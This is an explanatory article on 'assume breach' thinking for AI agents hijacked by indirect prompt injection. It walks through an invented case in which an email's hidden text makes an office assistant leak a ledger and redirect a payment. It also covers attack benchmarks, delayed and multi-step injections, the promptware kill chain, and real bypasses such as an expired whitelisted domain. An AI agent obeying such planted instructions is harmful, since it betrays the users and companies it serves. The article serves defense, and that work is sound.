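# What "assume breach" means when a prompt injection takes over an AI agent in the middle of a session

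## What does "assume breach" mean, and why apply it to AI agents?

To "assume breach" is to design and run a computer system as though an attacker were already inside it. The principle developed in office networks and data centres, where it changed what defenders build and what they practise. Security agencies and AI laboratories now give similar advice about AI agents, which are language models that work towards a user's goal by calling tools such as email, file search or a payment system. An attacker can plant text in a web page or an email that an agent will later read, and the agent may act on it. No known defence prevents this every time, so whoever builds an agent has to decide in advance how much harm it could do if an attacker took control of it.

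### From the network's edge to zero trust

Organisations long defended their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall between the internet and the internal machines. A person who had logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of files and servers. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2020, points out that attackers who get past the edge can then move unhindered from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. An employee who opens a malicious attachment can therefore expose the payroll server.

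Several groups had seen the problem much earlier. NIST's history includes "black core", a US defence strategy that shifted attention from the network's edge to individual transactions, and the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the idea that a machine should not be trusted just because of its place on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the larger idea.

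Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) put the idea more bluntly in a December 2010 speech, after WikiLeaks had posted some 250,000 US diplomatic cables online. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," she said, according to eWeek. Both eWeek and Fox News reported her saying that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed on the agency's networks. The idea had a name by 2012, when Carr's *Assumption of Breach* (2012) recalled a discussion of research priorities for US intelligence. One of the few proposals to survive that discussion was to stop relying on keeping intruders out and assume they were already in. Microsoft was using the phrase for its cloud business by November 2014, when its *Red Teaming* (2014) presented the company's in-house attack team.

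The clearest official definition is in NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), which tells defenders to work "with the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". It advises them to deny access by default, examine every user, device and request closely, and log and inspect what happens. Zero trust is a way of building a network in which software decides on each request separately and never grants access because of an earlier login. Assume breach is the premise that justifies this laborious design. A primer that the US Department of Defense issued in January 2026 still lists assume breach among the principles of zero trust.

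In one NSA example, an attacker takes over an employee's laptop through a browser flaw. On a traditional network, the attacker uses the employee's credentials, maps the surroundings, gains higher privileges and moves outward until they can reach large stores of data. Engineers who build a zero trust network assume breach, so they divide the network into segments, which leaves the attacker less to map and fewer places to go. They also give each account least privilege, meaning only the access its owner's work requires, and use software to monitor accounts, devices and data for unusual activity. The NSA concedes that "a level of compromise occurs", but the attacker gets less and the defenders react sooner.

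Another of the agency's examples is closer to the case of an AI agent. An attacker hides malicious code in a popular network device, which an organisation has installed and keeps up to date. On a traditional network, everything else trusts that device. Under zero trust, the device may open only a few approved connections, so the network will probably block the hidden code when it tries to contact the attacker's server. This works even if nobody has recognised the attack, because the rule limits what the device may do whether or not it has been compromised.

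Security teams also began to practise recovery before they needed it. Microsoft keeps full-time Red Teams, who attack its live production cloud services with the methods of real adversaries, and Blue Teams, who defend them. In these war games, staff rehearse incident response, continuous monitoring, forensics and recovery (Shinder, 2016, *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*). A team that has restored a system in an exercise knows which of its backups are usable, which a team with only a written plan may not know.

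### How an agent works, and how an attacker gets in

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using all the tokens so far to compute which is likely to come next. On its own, a model cannot open a file or send an email. An agent can, because ordinary software around the model, called the harness, checks the model's output for tool calls. A tool call is a passage in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a file-reading tool and the name of a file. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

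The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's earlier messages and whatever the tools have returned. A step is one model output and its result, usually a tool call and what came back. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does until it replies, which may take one step or fifty. A session is a series of turns that share one context.

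In an invented example, a small company uses an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent can read the company's files and email, send messages, make bank payments and save notes to a memory it consults in later sessions. In turn 1 the user asks about the company's spending, and the agent reads the private ledger. In turn 3 the user asks it to go through a supplier's email, which contains ordinary business text and instructions that a human reader would not see. The instructions are to send the ledger to an outside address, pay the supplier's next invoice into a new account, and save that account to memory. Turn 4 is harmless. In turn 5 the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice for £8,400.

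A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model as a user, usually to get around the developer's rules. An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while working, as with the supplier's email. Untrusted content is anything in the context that an outsider could have written, and a useful agent reads a lot of it. The takeover begins when the injected text, rather than the user's request, first determines one of the agent's actions.

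The attacker needs only the address of an inbox, because the agent already has every permission the attack requires. The attacker doesn't log in, steal a password or run a program on the company's machines. In turn 5, the injected text is still in the context alongside the user's genuine request.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection looks very similar to an older problem in database software called SQL injection. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name and make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

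In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model uses everything in its context to predict the next token, so the user's request and the supplier's email enter the same calculation.

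Developers try to mark the difference by having the harness label which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and laboratories train their models to give some of these sources priority over others. This helps, but the model receives the labels as tokens too, and it only learned to defer to them in training, so that deference can fail on text unlike what it trained on. David C describes all such methods as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not contain it, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

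The NCSC article offers a better comparison, the confused deputy, an older kind of flaw in which a program with high privileges uses them for someone who has few. Suppose a company's reporting program is allowed to write to any folder on the server, but a clerk isn't. The clerk asks for a report and gives the payroll file as the place to save it. The program overwrites the payroll file because the operating system checks the program's permissions, not the clerk's. The fix is to make the program check the clerk's permissions before it writes.

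That repair works because the program can identify which request came from the clerk. When the office assistant proposes a payment in turn 5, the bank receives a request with the company's full authority behind it. The same check would require knowing whether the account number reflects what the user wants or what the email's author wants, and the model's output doesn't reliably show which. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a model the developer can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion, and should plan for an impact equal to that of giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

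Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not stop every attack. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu report that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One attack from 2025, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, was written as a routine email about staff restructuring and said that the assistant was fully authorised to fetch and submit an employee's details. In testing, it worked half of the time with one particular user request. They note that a filter has to detect a lie to catch such a message, often without the necessary context. The office assistant has the same problem when an email says that payments to a supplier should go to a new account. The email is plain data, and it is plausible because suppliers do change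 banks. A false one can match a true one word for word, because the difference is in who sent it and why, which can't be determined from the text alone.

### How much prevention leaves over

Researchers measure resistance to injection by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached, which depends heavily on who attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to talk a model out of its rules). It used adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind and adjusted until something gets through. With automated search and human testers, these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The original tests had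 largely relied on fixed lists of attacks or weak search methods. The result concerns the defences of its day, and models have improved since, but it is still a reason to check how hard the attackers tried when a reported ASR is low.

OpenAI's figures from August 2026 come from a more demanding test. The company trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 0.05 per cent of attempts. In OpenAI's indirect tests, where the malicious text arrives through a tool, the average success rate was 3.77 per cent against Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 per cent against the related models Terra and Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate, and the supplier's email is an indirect attack. These rates are measured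 across test environments and are not the probability that a given company will suffer a breach.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded Sol in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, including over longer runs. But a jailbreak comes from the user, so this improvement is only weak evidence of how well Astra resists a prompt injection planted in an email.

A single prompt injection rate for a model hides how much the result depends on the setting and the number of attempts. SuperAlign, an outside site that draws on Anthropic's own tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time against an agent operating a graphical desktop without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a constrained coding setting, none of 200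 attempts against the same model succeeded. If each attempt on the desktop agent had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have worked, so some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attempts.

There is also evidence that prevention can get much better. On a benchmark of 19 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, single attempts succeeded about 18 per cent of the time against Opus 4.6 but 0.1 per cent of the time against the later Claude Mythos Preview, whose rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts. These figures, like SuperAlign's, are second-hand. They come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card (the test report a laboratory publishes with a model). If they are right, a determined attacker who could once expect to succeed within a handful of tries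 would now need many more.

The remaining risk is still a problem because an attacker can easily email many companies. An attacker who sends the supplier's message to 1,000 companies with similar assistants would take over about 38 assistants at a success rate of 3.77 per cent, or one at 0.1 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because a crude mass mailing will do worse than a trained attacker and a carefully aimed one may do better. However low the average rate is, if one company's assistant follows the instructions in turn 3, that company's loss depends on the tools the assistant can use.

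### What agencies and laboratories advise

Four publications gave advice for this situation between December 2025 and June 2026. All four state the idea of "assume breach" without using the phrase, but they differ in how far they take it.

The NCSC article recommends that developers focus more on deterministic safeguards, which are limits in ordinary software that work the same way whatever the model produces, than on stopping malicious content from reaching the model. It repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes information from that party. It also describes prompt injection as a residual risk that the system's owner must knowingly accept, and warns against any product whose vendor claims to "stop" it.

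OpenAI compares an AI agent to a human employee. A customer service agent who can grant refunds will sooner or later believe a false story, so the employer caps refunds in software and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI wants systems with AI agents to limit the impact of manipulation in the same way, "even if some attacks succeed". It recommends that developers ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position and then build those.

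The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most detailed and most restrictive advice. The cyber security agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand), including the NSA and the NCSC, co-wrote it. One of its scenarios resembles the invented session. In it, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

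The agencies ask organisations to apply zero trust principles to agents, which implicitly includes assuming breach. They also want tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from an agent's compromise, and containment that limits the blast radius, meaning the most damage an attacker can do from the position already gained. Segmentation, least privilege, monitoring and rehearsal all come from the network security literature, applied here to agents instead of laptops. But the agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out an assistant that reads the private ledger and pays invoices.

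In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is more permissive. It agrees that security should not rest on detection alone and recommends limits outside the model that manipulated text cannot override. It notes that the same injection may do little in a sandboxed agent with narrow permissions but cause a data leak in one with access to the file system and stored credentials. But it also weighs these limits against usability and expects some skilled, risk-tolerant people to use agents for sensitive work.

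The disagreement is over who may accept the remaining risk. The Forum's members sell agents, so they have an interest in letting more companies accept it. But the stricter position also has a drawback, because an assistant that may not touch anything sensitive is of little use to an accounts department. Companies that connect agents to their books anyway have set aside the agencies' first piece of advice, so the technical limits are their only protection.

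### Does the principle excuse weak prevention?

One worry is that if everyone accepts that some injections will succeed, a laboratory could release a model that follows planted text one time in 27 and leave its customers to contain the results. The history of the principle gives some support to this worry. In 2016 Shinder invited Microsoft's cloud customers to consider putting more of their resources into detecting and responding to breaches "versus trying to prevent attacks", and money spent on detection and response can't be spent on prevention.

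Microsoft meant the principle to supplement prevention, not replace it. Shinder, in *Lessons Learned*, told readers to keep using the measures they had used for decades to keep attackers out, and to plan for a breach because those measures would not always be enough. Microsoft (2019) likewise said it holds this posture "despite the confidence we have in the defensive protections in place".

Preventing attacks and limiting their damage both reduce the expected loss, which is N × p × L, where N is the number of attempts, p the attack success rate and L the average loss from one success. With 1,000 attempts, an attack success rate of 3.77 per cent and a loss of £8,400 per success, the expected loss is about £317,000. A better model with an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent reduces it to £8,400. Keeping the weaker model but capping payments to new accounts at £500 reduces it to about £19,000.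 Using both measures reduces it to £500, so each is still useful when the other is in place.

Weak prevention also makes containment less effective over time. The NSA warns that administrators may tire of denying requests by default and always assuming a breach is under way, and that the benefits fade when they do. If attackers take over an agent every week, it will produce so many alarms and approval requests that somebody will stop reading them.

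The formula leaves out losses that a company cannot survive even once. A company can't take back a ledger that has reached a competitor, and a low p only makes that leak less likely. For such losses, the company has to limit L beforehand by restricting what the agent can reach. If no limit makes the remaining risk tolerable, David C suggests that the task may not be a good use of a language model.

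## What does an attacker gain when an injection succeeds in the middle of a session?

An attacker who takes over an agent can use whatever the agent has already read and whatever its tools can do, so the attacker's gain depends on when the injection succeeds. At the start of turn 1, the office assistant has read nothing private. By turn 5, it has the company's ledger in its context and a genuine request to move money, so an injection can do more damage.

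### The session, turn by turn

The company gives the assistant the same tools in all five turns, so only the context changes.

| Turn | The user asks for | What the agent does | What this adds to the context | What the planted text could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of spending | Reads the ledger | The ledger, including the supplier's usual bank account | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The three largest costs | Answers without using a tool | The answer | Nothing yet |
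| 3 | A summary of the supplier's email | Reads the email | The email and its hidden instructions | Sending out the ledger, saving the new account to memory |
| 4 | A notice about opening hours | Writes it without using a tool | The notice | The same as in turn 3 |
| 5 | Payment of the £8,400 invoice | Looks up the invoice and pays it | The request, the invoice and the bank's confirmation | The same, and paying the attacker's account |

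The agent can send the ledger and save the new account as soon as it has read the email, because the ledger is already in its context. It can't follow the instruction about the next invoice until the user asks it to pay one, in turn 5. The context then contains two account numbers for the same supplier, one from the ledger and one from the email, and the model's output determines which one goes into the payment.

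Suppose the agent reads the email in turn 3 and ignores all its hidden instructions, but then uses the new account number in turn 5. The takeover begins in turn 5, so anyone who checked the agent's actions right after it read the email would have found nothing wrong.

### Why text from turn 3 can still take effect in turn 5

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, which proposes a defence against delayed attacks of this kind, describe the agent's loop with two quantities, the context, c, and the environment, o. The environment is everything outside the session that the tools can read or change, such as the inbox and the bank account. In slightly simplified notation, each step has three parts:

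1. The model turns the context into an action: a = M(c).
2. The harness adds the action and the tool's result to the context: c′ = H(a, c).
3. The action changes the environment: o′ = E(a, o).

The next step starts from c′ and o′. Since H only adds text, the email stays in every context after turn 3, and the model processes the hidden instructions again each time it produces an output. If the agent produces one output in turn 4 and three in turn 5, the email is part of the input four more times.

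The model also keeps no separate record that it disregarded the email. It computes each action from the whole context, and in turn 5 that context includes a request that makes paying the supplier the obvious next step. Disregarding the email in turn 3 is therefore weak evidence that the model will do so again in turn 5.

Some harnesses shorten a long context by dropping or summarising older text. This may remove the injected instruction or preserve it in a more convincing form. If the agent writes in its turn 3 summary that the supplier has changed banks, that claim now appears in the agent's own words and would stay in the context even if the harness deleted the email.

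*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can plant instructions that apply only after a later event, such as the user saying thank you. Some agents can't change their plans while they process untrusted content, but a delayed instruction gets around this restriction by taking effect at a later step. Researchers used the technique against Google Assistant in August 2025 by putting the instructions in a calendar invitation.

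### How this differs from a hacked computer

An attacker who breaks into an employee's laptop usually has to search for valuable files and then for a way into the bank account. Taking over the assistant in the middle of a session lets the attacker skip much of this work. The ledger is already in the assistant's context, so sending it out takes one tool call, and the company has already authorised the assistant to make payments.

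The attacker also benefits from other people's trust. The user has seen the assistant answer correctly in turns 1 and 2, so they have less reason to check an account number in turn 5. Any message the assistant sends comes from the company's address. Brodt and colleagues add that a compromised email assistant can imitate its owner's writing style, so the recipient has little reason to be suspicious.

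In other respects the attacker is worse off than on a laptop, where they can run a program, read its output and try again. Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with operating-system command injection, in which an attacker slips a command into text that a program passes to the operating system. The operating system runs that command the same way every time, and the damage can affect the whole machine, whereas a language model's response to planted text varies and the damage is limited to what the application's permissions and tools allow.

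Attack success rates can vary widely. Zhang and colleagues attacked three undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The average success rate was 26 per cent with GPT-4o, 33 per cent with Qwen3-Max and 39 per cent with GPT-3.5-turbo. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it ranged from 14 to 74 per cent depending on the style of the injected text. None of these models is current, so the variation is more informative than the rates themselves.

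The attacker often can't see what happened, either. Whoever sent the supplier's email learns that the injection worked if the ledger or the £8,400 arrives. If nothing arrives, they can't tell whether the model ignored the instructions, a filter removed them or nobody asked the assistant to read the email. That makes it hard to improve the next attempt.

These disadvantages largely disappear if the agent has a terminal, a tool for running commands on a computer. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-use agent in October 2024 and the coding agent Devin in August 2025, researchers planted text that made each agent run code that installed conventional malware. From that point the attacker controls a computer and no longer depends on the model. The office assistant has no terminal, so the immediate damage is limited to what it can do with files, email, payments and notes.

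### An extra call, a wrong value or a false answer

If the agent follows the hidden instructions to send out the ledger or save the new account, it has to make a tool call for each. Either call would stand out in a log of turn 3, because the user only wanted a summary.

The redirected payment would not stand out in the same way. The user asked for one payment, and the agent makes one with the right amount and supplier name but the wrong account number. A check that compared the list of tool calls with the user's request would find no discrepancy. Brodt and colleagues identify this gap in plan-then-execute designs, in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. Planted text can't add a call to that list, but it may still change the values inside a call.

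An injection can also do harm without any tool call, by changing what the agent tells the user. In turn 3 the assistant might report that the supplier has a new bank account and recommend updating the payment details. If the user pays the new account through the bank's website, the company loses £8,400 and the agent's log shows no payment. In a December 2024 demonstration, hidden text on a web page manipulated the answers of ChatGPT's search feature in this way. A false answer can also conceal other damage, for example if the agent pays the attacker but says it paid the supplier's usual account.

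Researchers often leave false answers out of their measurements. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent commits an unauthorised action, meaning a tool call that takes effect in the world. By that standard, an attack fails if it misleads the user into making a payment by hand. A low attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model misinforms its user.

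### Does an injection weaken when it arrives later?

By turn 3, the assistant has already read the ledger and answered two questions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether this legitimate text makes the model less likely to follow an injected instruction. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls, much as the office assistant does.

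Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, each with a task that an agent could complete by calling three tools in order. The attacks were meant to leak calendar or file data, redirect email, raise someone's access rights or delete data. In each run, one tool returned the planted text along with its normal result. Depth 1 means this was the first tool in the sequence, depth 2 the second, and so on. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address, file path or other target appeared in a call to a tool that could act on it.

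With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the ASR fell from 60 per cent at depth 1 to zero at depths 4 and 5. The picture changes if the runs in which the agent never met the planted text are set apart:

| Depth | Runs | Runs that met the planted text | Runs that followed it | ASR | Success among runs that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
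| 3 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

One calendar scenario shows why the agent never read the planted text in so many runs. The user asked which meetings were scheduled for the week. When the calendar tool returned the planted text, the agent emailed data to the attacker. When Rashidi moved the text to the contact lookup, the agent read the calendar, answered the user and stopped without looking up a contact. Every task ended before depth 4, so an agent could reach depths 4 and 5 only by making unnecessary calls.

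The ASR is the chance that the agent encounters the injected text multiplied by the chance that it follows the text after encountering it. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 12 times at depth 1 but only twice at depth 3, where the agent encountered the text seven times. If the agent had followed the text two-thirds of the time at every depth, those seven encounters would have produced between four and five successes. So of the ten successes lost, about seven were lost because the agent never encountered the text, and fewer than three because it followed the text less often.

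Rashidi suggests the remaining decline may be real, because two ordinary tool results establish what the task is about and make a stray instruction look irrelevant. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and offers alternatives, one being that runs reaching a third tool come from longer and different tasks. The counts are too small to show whether the decline is real. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 about 18 per cent of the time.

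With so few runs, each one also has a large effect on the rates. One of the two successes at depth 3 came from an agent that called the third tool first, so the injection wasn't late. Without that run, the rate at depth 3 is one in six. In the file-leaking scenarios, by contrast, successes rose from two out of four at depth 1 to three out of four at depth 2.

The office assistant would get little of the protection that Rashidi measured. That experiment measured depth by the number of tool calls within one task. The supplier's email arrives in a later turn, and the user asks the agent to read it, so the agent is almost certain to encounter the injected text. The experiment also didn't test instructions that take effect only after the user's next request.

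Another of Rashidi's observations makes turn 5 look more dangerous. The scenarios that never succeeded tended to ask for something unrelated to the task, such as adding a hidden recipient to a thank-you email. Asking the agent to forward a financial report it was already summarising worked better. Rashidi noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test it separately. If the pattern holds, the assistant is more likely to use a wrong account number in a payment it was already going to make than to send out the ledger while summarising an email.

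Rashidi proposes that developers could save effort by cleaning only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successes occurred at depth 1. In the invented session, developers following that rule would clean the company's own ledger but not the supplier's email. Rashidi concedes that an attacker could defeat this rule in file-reading tasks by moving the planted text to the second tool.

The same tests against Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no successes at any depth. But in 9 of the 20 runs at depth 1, the model called no tools, so the planted text never reached it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and never followed the planted instruction. Rashidi warns that Haiku's attack success rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60 per cent if its work required tools every time. Those 11 runs are evidence against so large a rise, but they are still compatible with a true rate of around a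 quarter.

### What changes when the attack takes several steps

The attacker in Rashidi's experiment has one piece of text in one place. A more persistent attacker could plant text in several things the agent reads. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments.

They test five kinds of attack. In two of them, intent hijacking and tool chaining, the attacker is the user, which is a different problem from the supplier's email. The other three work through content that the agent reads. In objective drifting, the attacker gradually shifts the agent's priorities. For example, product descriptions can lead a shopping agent to favour a brand when its user asked for low prices, so the agent still buys something for the user, but it buys the wrong product. Memory poisoning works through notes the agent saves for later,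 and task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's.

Task injection most resembles the supplier's email. The attacker leads the agent to the harmful action through steps that look relevant, rather than demanding it outright. An agent adding a calendar event might first find a reason to search the inbox, and then find a reason there to send an email. A second language model plays the attacker and writes each piece of text after seeing the agent's actions and replies, for up to five rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared this with a single fixed message that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first.

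| Model behind the agent | ASR, single message | ASR, several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Against GPT-5.1, the single message succeeded about one time in 50, while the longer attack succeeded about one time in five. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted both, but attacks on it succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time when the planted text first passed through the agent's saved memory. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so the table is mainly useful for showing that a single-message test can miss a weakness.

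The comparison changes several things at once, because the longer attack has more steps, adapts to the agent and disguises its purpose. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more rounds raised the ASR more than letting the attacker spend longer revising each message. But the attacker in these tests could watch the agent, which the supplier's correspondent can't do. An attacker who sent five emails without seeing any result would probably do worse.

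Lengthening one planted text does not substitute for real steps in the session. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested injections containing an invented conversation in which a user and an assistant have already discussed the attacker's request and agreed to it. The agent reads the entire conversation in a single tool result. Adding turns to this conversation left the attack success rate roughly the same.

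The longer conversations reduced utility under attack, the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly while an attack is present. Chang and colleagues suggest that the repetition draws the model away from the user's request. This is a disadvantage for the attacker, because a user whose task goes undone may investigate. A redirected payment is less likely to prompt an investigation, because the user asked for a payment and sees that the agent made one.

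### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which security engineers use to find places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues propose one for promptware, their name for prompts that work like malware. Its seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. They note that attackers may skip, merge or reorder the stages.

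Initial access happens in turn 3, when the supplier's email enters the context. Privilege escalation here means jailbreaking the model. The attacker can skip this if the request is ordinary work for the agent, as paying an invoice is for the office assistant. Reconnaissance happens after initial access, whereas in a conventional attack it comes before the break-in. The planted text gets the model to find out which files and tools are within reach, so the attacker doesn't need to know them in advance. Actions on objective are the harm, such as the leaked ledger or the stolen £8,400. All four stages can occur within one session.

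Persistence usually means that an injection survives into later sessions, either in saved memory or in a document the agent may open again. But Brodt and colleagues also recognise persistence within a session. Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that researchers demonstrated in January 2026, began with a prompt inside a web link. Copilot then repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server.

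This let the attacker give the compromised system new orders while the session was still running, an ability called command and control. An attacker who relies on a single email can't change the instructions after sending it. The technique requires an agent that fetches content from the internet. Only 2 of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed achieved it through prompts alone.

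Lateral movement, the spread of an attack to other agents, users or applications, can start within the session but has effects outside it. For example, the office assistant could send a customer an email containing a copy of the hidden instructions, and the customer's own assistant might then follow them.

At least 21 of the 36 cases went through four or more stages, and none went through more than five. The three cases from 2023 had two or three stages, while most of those from 2025 and early 2026 had at least four. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and Brodt and colleagues chose the cases for their prominence, so they show what is possible but not how often companies suffer such attacks.

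A longer attack chain doesn't necessarily cost the victim more. In November 2024, someone used prompts to make Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, transfer about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial loss from promptware, and the attack took only three stages. Redirecting the supplier's payment could take two, initial access in turn 3 and the payment in turn 5. A company that concentrated on blocking the five stages in between would still lose the £8,400.

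## What limits hold even if the agent obeys the attacker completely?

A limit holds against an agent that obeys its attacker only if the company sets it before the session begins and software outside the model enforces it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a design for keeping customers' data separate, assumes that the attacker chooses every tool call and every value in it, and requires the protection to work anyway. A line in the developer's prompt such as "never pay a new account" doesn't meet this standard, because the model may not follow it.

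No single limit would stop all three instructions in the supplier's email, so the company in the invented session needs several.

### Isolating processes and files

Isolation confines the agent's programs within a boundary that the model does not help enforce. A sandbox restricts which files and connections a program can use on an ordinary computer. A virtual machine is stricter because it runs a separate operating system with access only to the folders someone has attached.

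In the invented session, the company lets the file tool open only the accounts folder. If the agent followed an instruction in the supplier's email to fetch staff records, the tool would block the request. But the agent needs the ledger in turn 1, so the ledger has to be inside the boundary, and isolation doesn't stop the agent from putting it in an outgoing email or making the payment. McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a sandbox gives no protection against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job.

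*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) measured how far attackers got with 150 hijacking attempts on each of four open-source agents that analyse databases. Among the agents that connected to the database, successful attacks most often had effects that lasted into later turns of the session. A few attacks on three of the agents reached the host computer, where they could schedule tasks that kept running the attacker's commands. The sandbox around the fourth agent, DB-GPT, prevented this. A sandbox can therefore protect the computer and still leave the attacker in control of the rest of the session.

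Isolation usually fails because engineers make mistakes when building the boundary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes several. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the shortcut before checking the file's location. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, three reported flaws let an attacker's project settings run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software held up, while the parts it had written itself failed.

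### Restricting outgoing traffic

Egress controls limit where data can go. Typically, a program called a proxy compares the destination of each outgoing request with a list of permitted domains and blocks requests to any other domain.

Blocking access to files or outgoing requests can work even when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking either access to the file or the outgoing request.

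For the office assistant, the restriction has to be in the email tool. The assistant connects to the company's mail server whoever the recipient is, so a filter on its network traffic can't block messages by recipient. If the email tool accepts only addresses from the company's address book, it will refuse to send the ledger to an unknown address. But it will still send the ledger to the supplier, so an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can get it there.

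Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar weakness. Its proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's access key and instructions to upload the user's files. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain, but the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now lets a request through only if it carries the access token issued for that session. It also advises developers to treat approving a domain as permission to use every function on that domain.

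### The lapsed domain at Salesforce

An approved domain can also pass to a new owner. Noma Labs, an AI security company's research team, found this problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records, and published its findings on 25 September 2025. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a forum repost of that report.

The researchers used a public web form that lets potential customers contact a company. They wrote instructions into the description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters, and Salesforce stored the text with the company's other enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to answer that enquiry, the agent also looked up other customers' email addresses and put them into the URL of an image in its reply. Loading the image sent the addresses to the server that hosted it.

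Salesforce guarded against this with a list of the domains from which its pages could load images. One domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. The filter worked as designed and allowed the request, so the data went to a server they controlled. Noma considered the lapsed domain essential to getting the data out.

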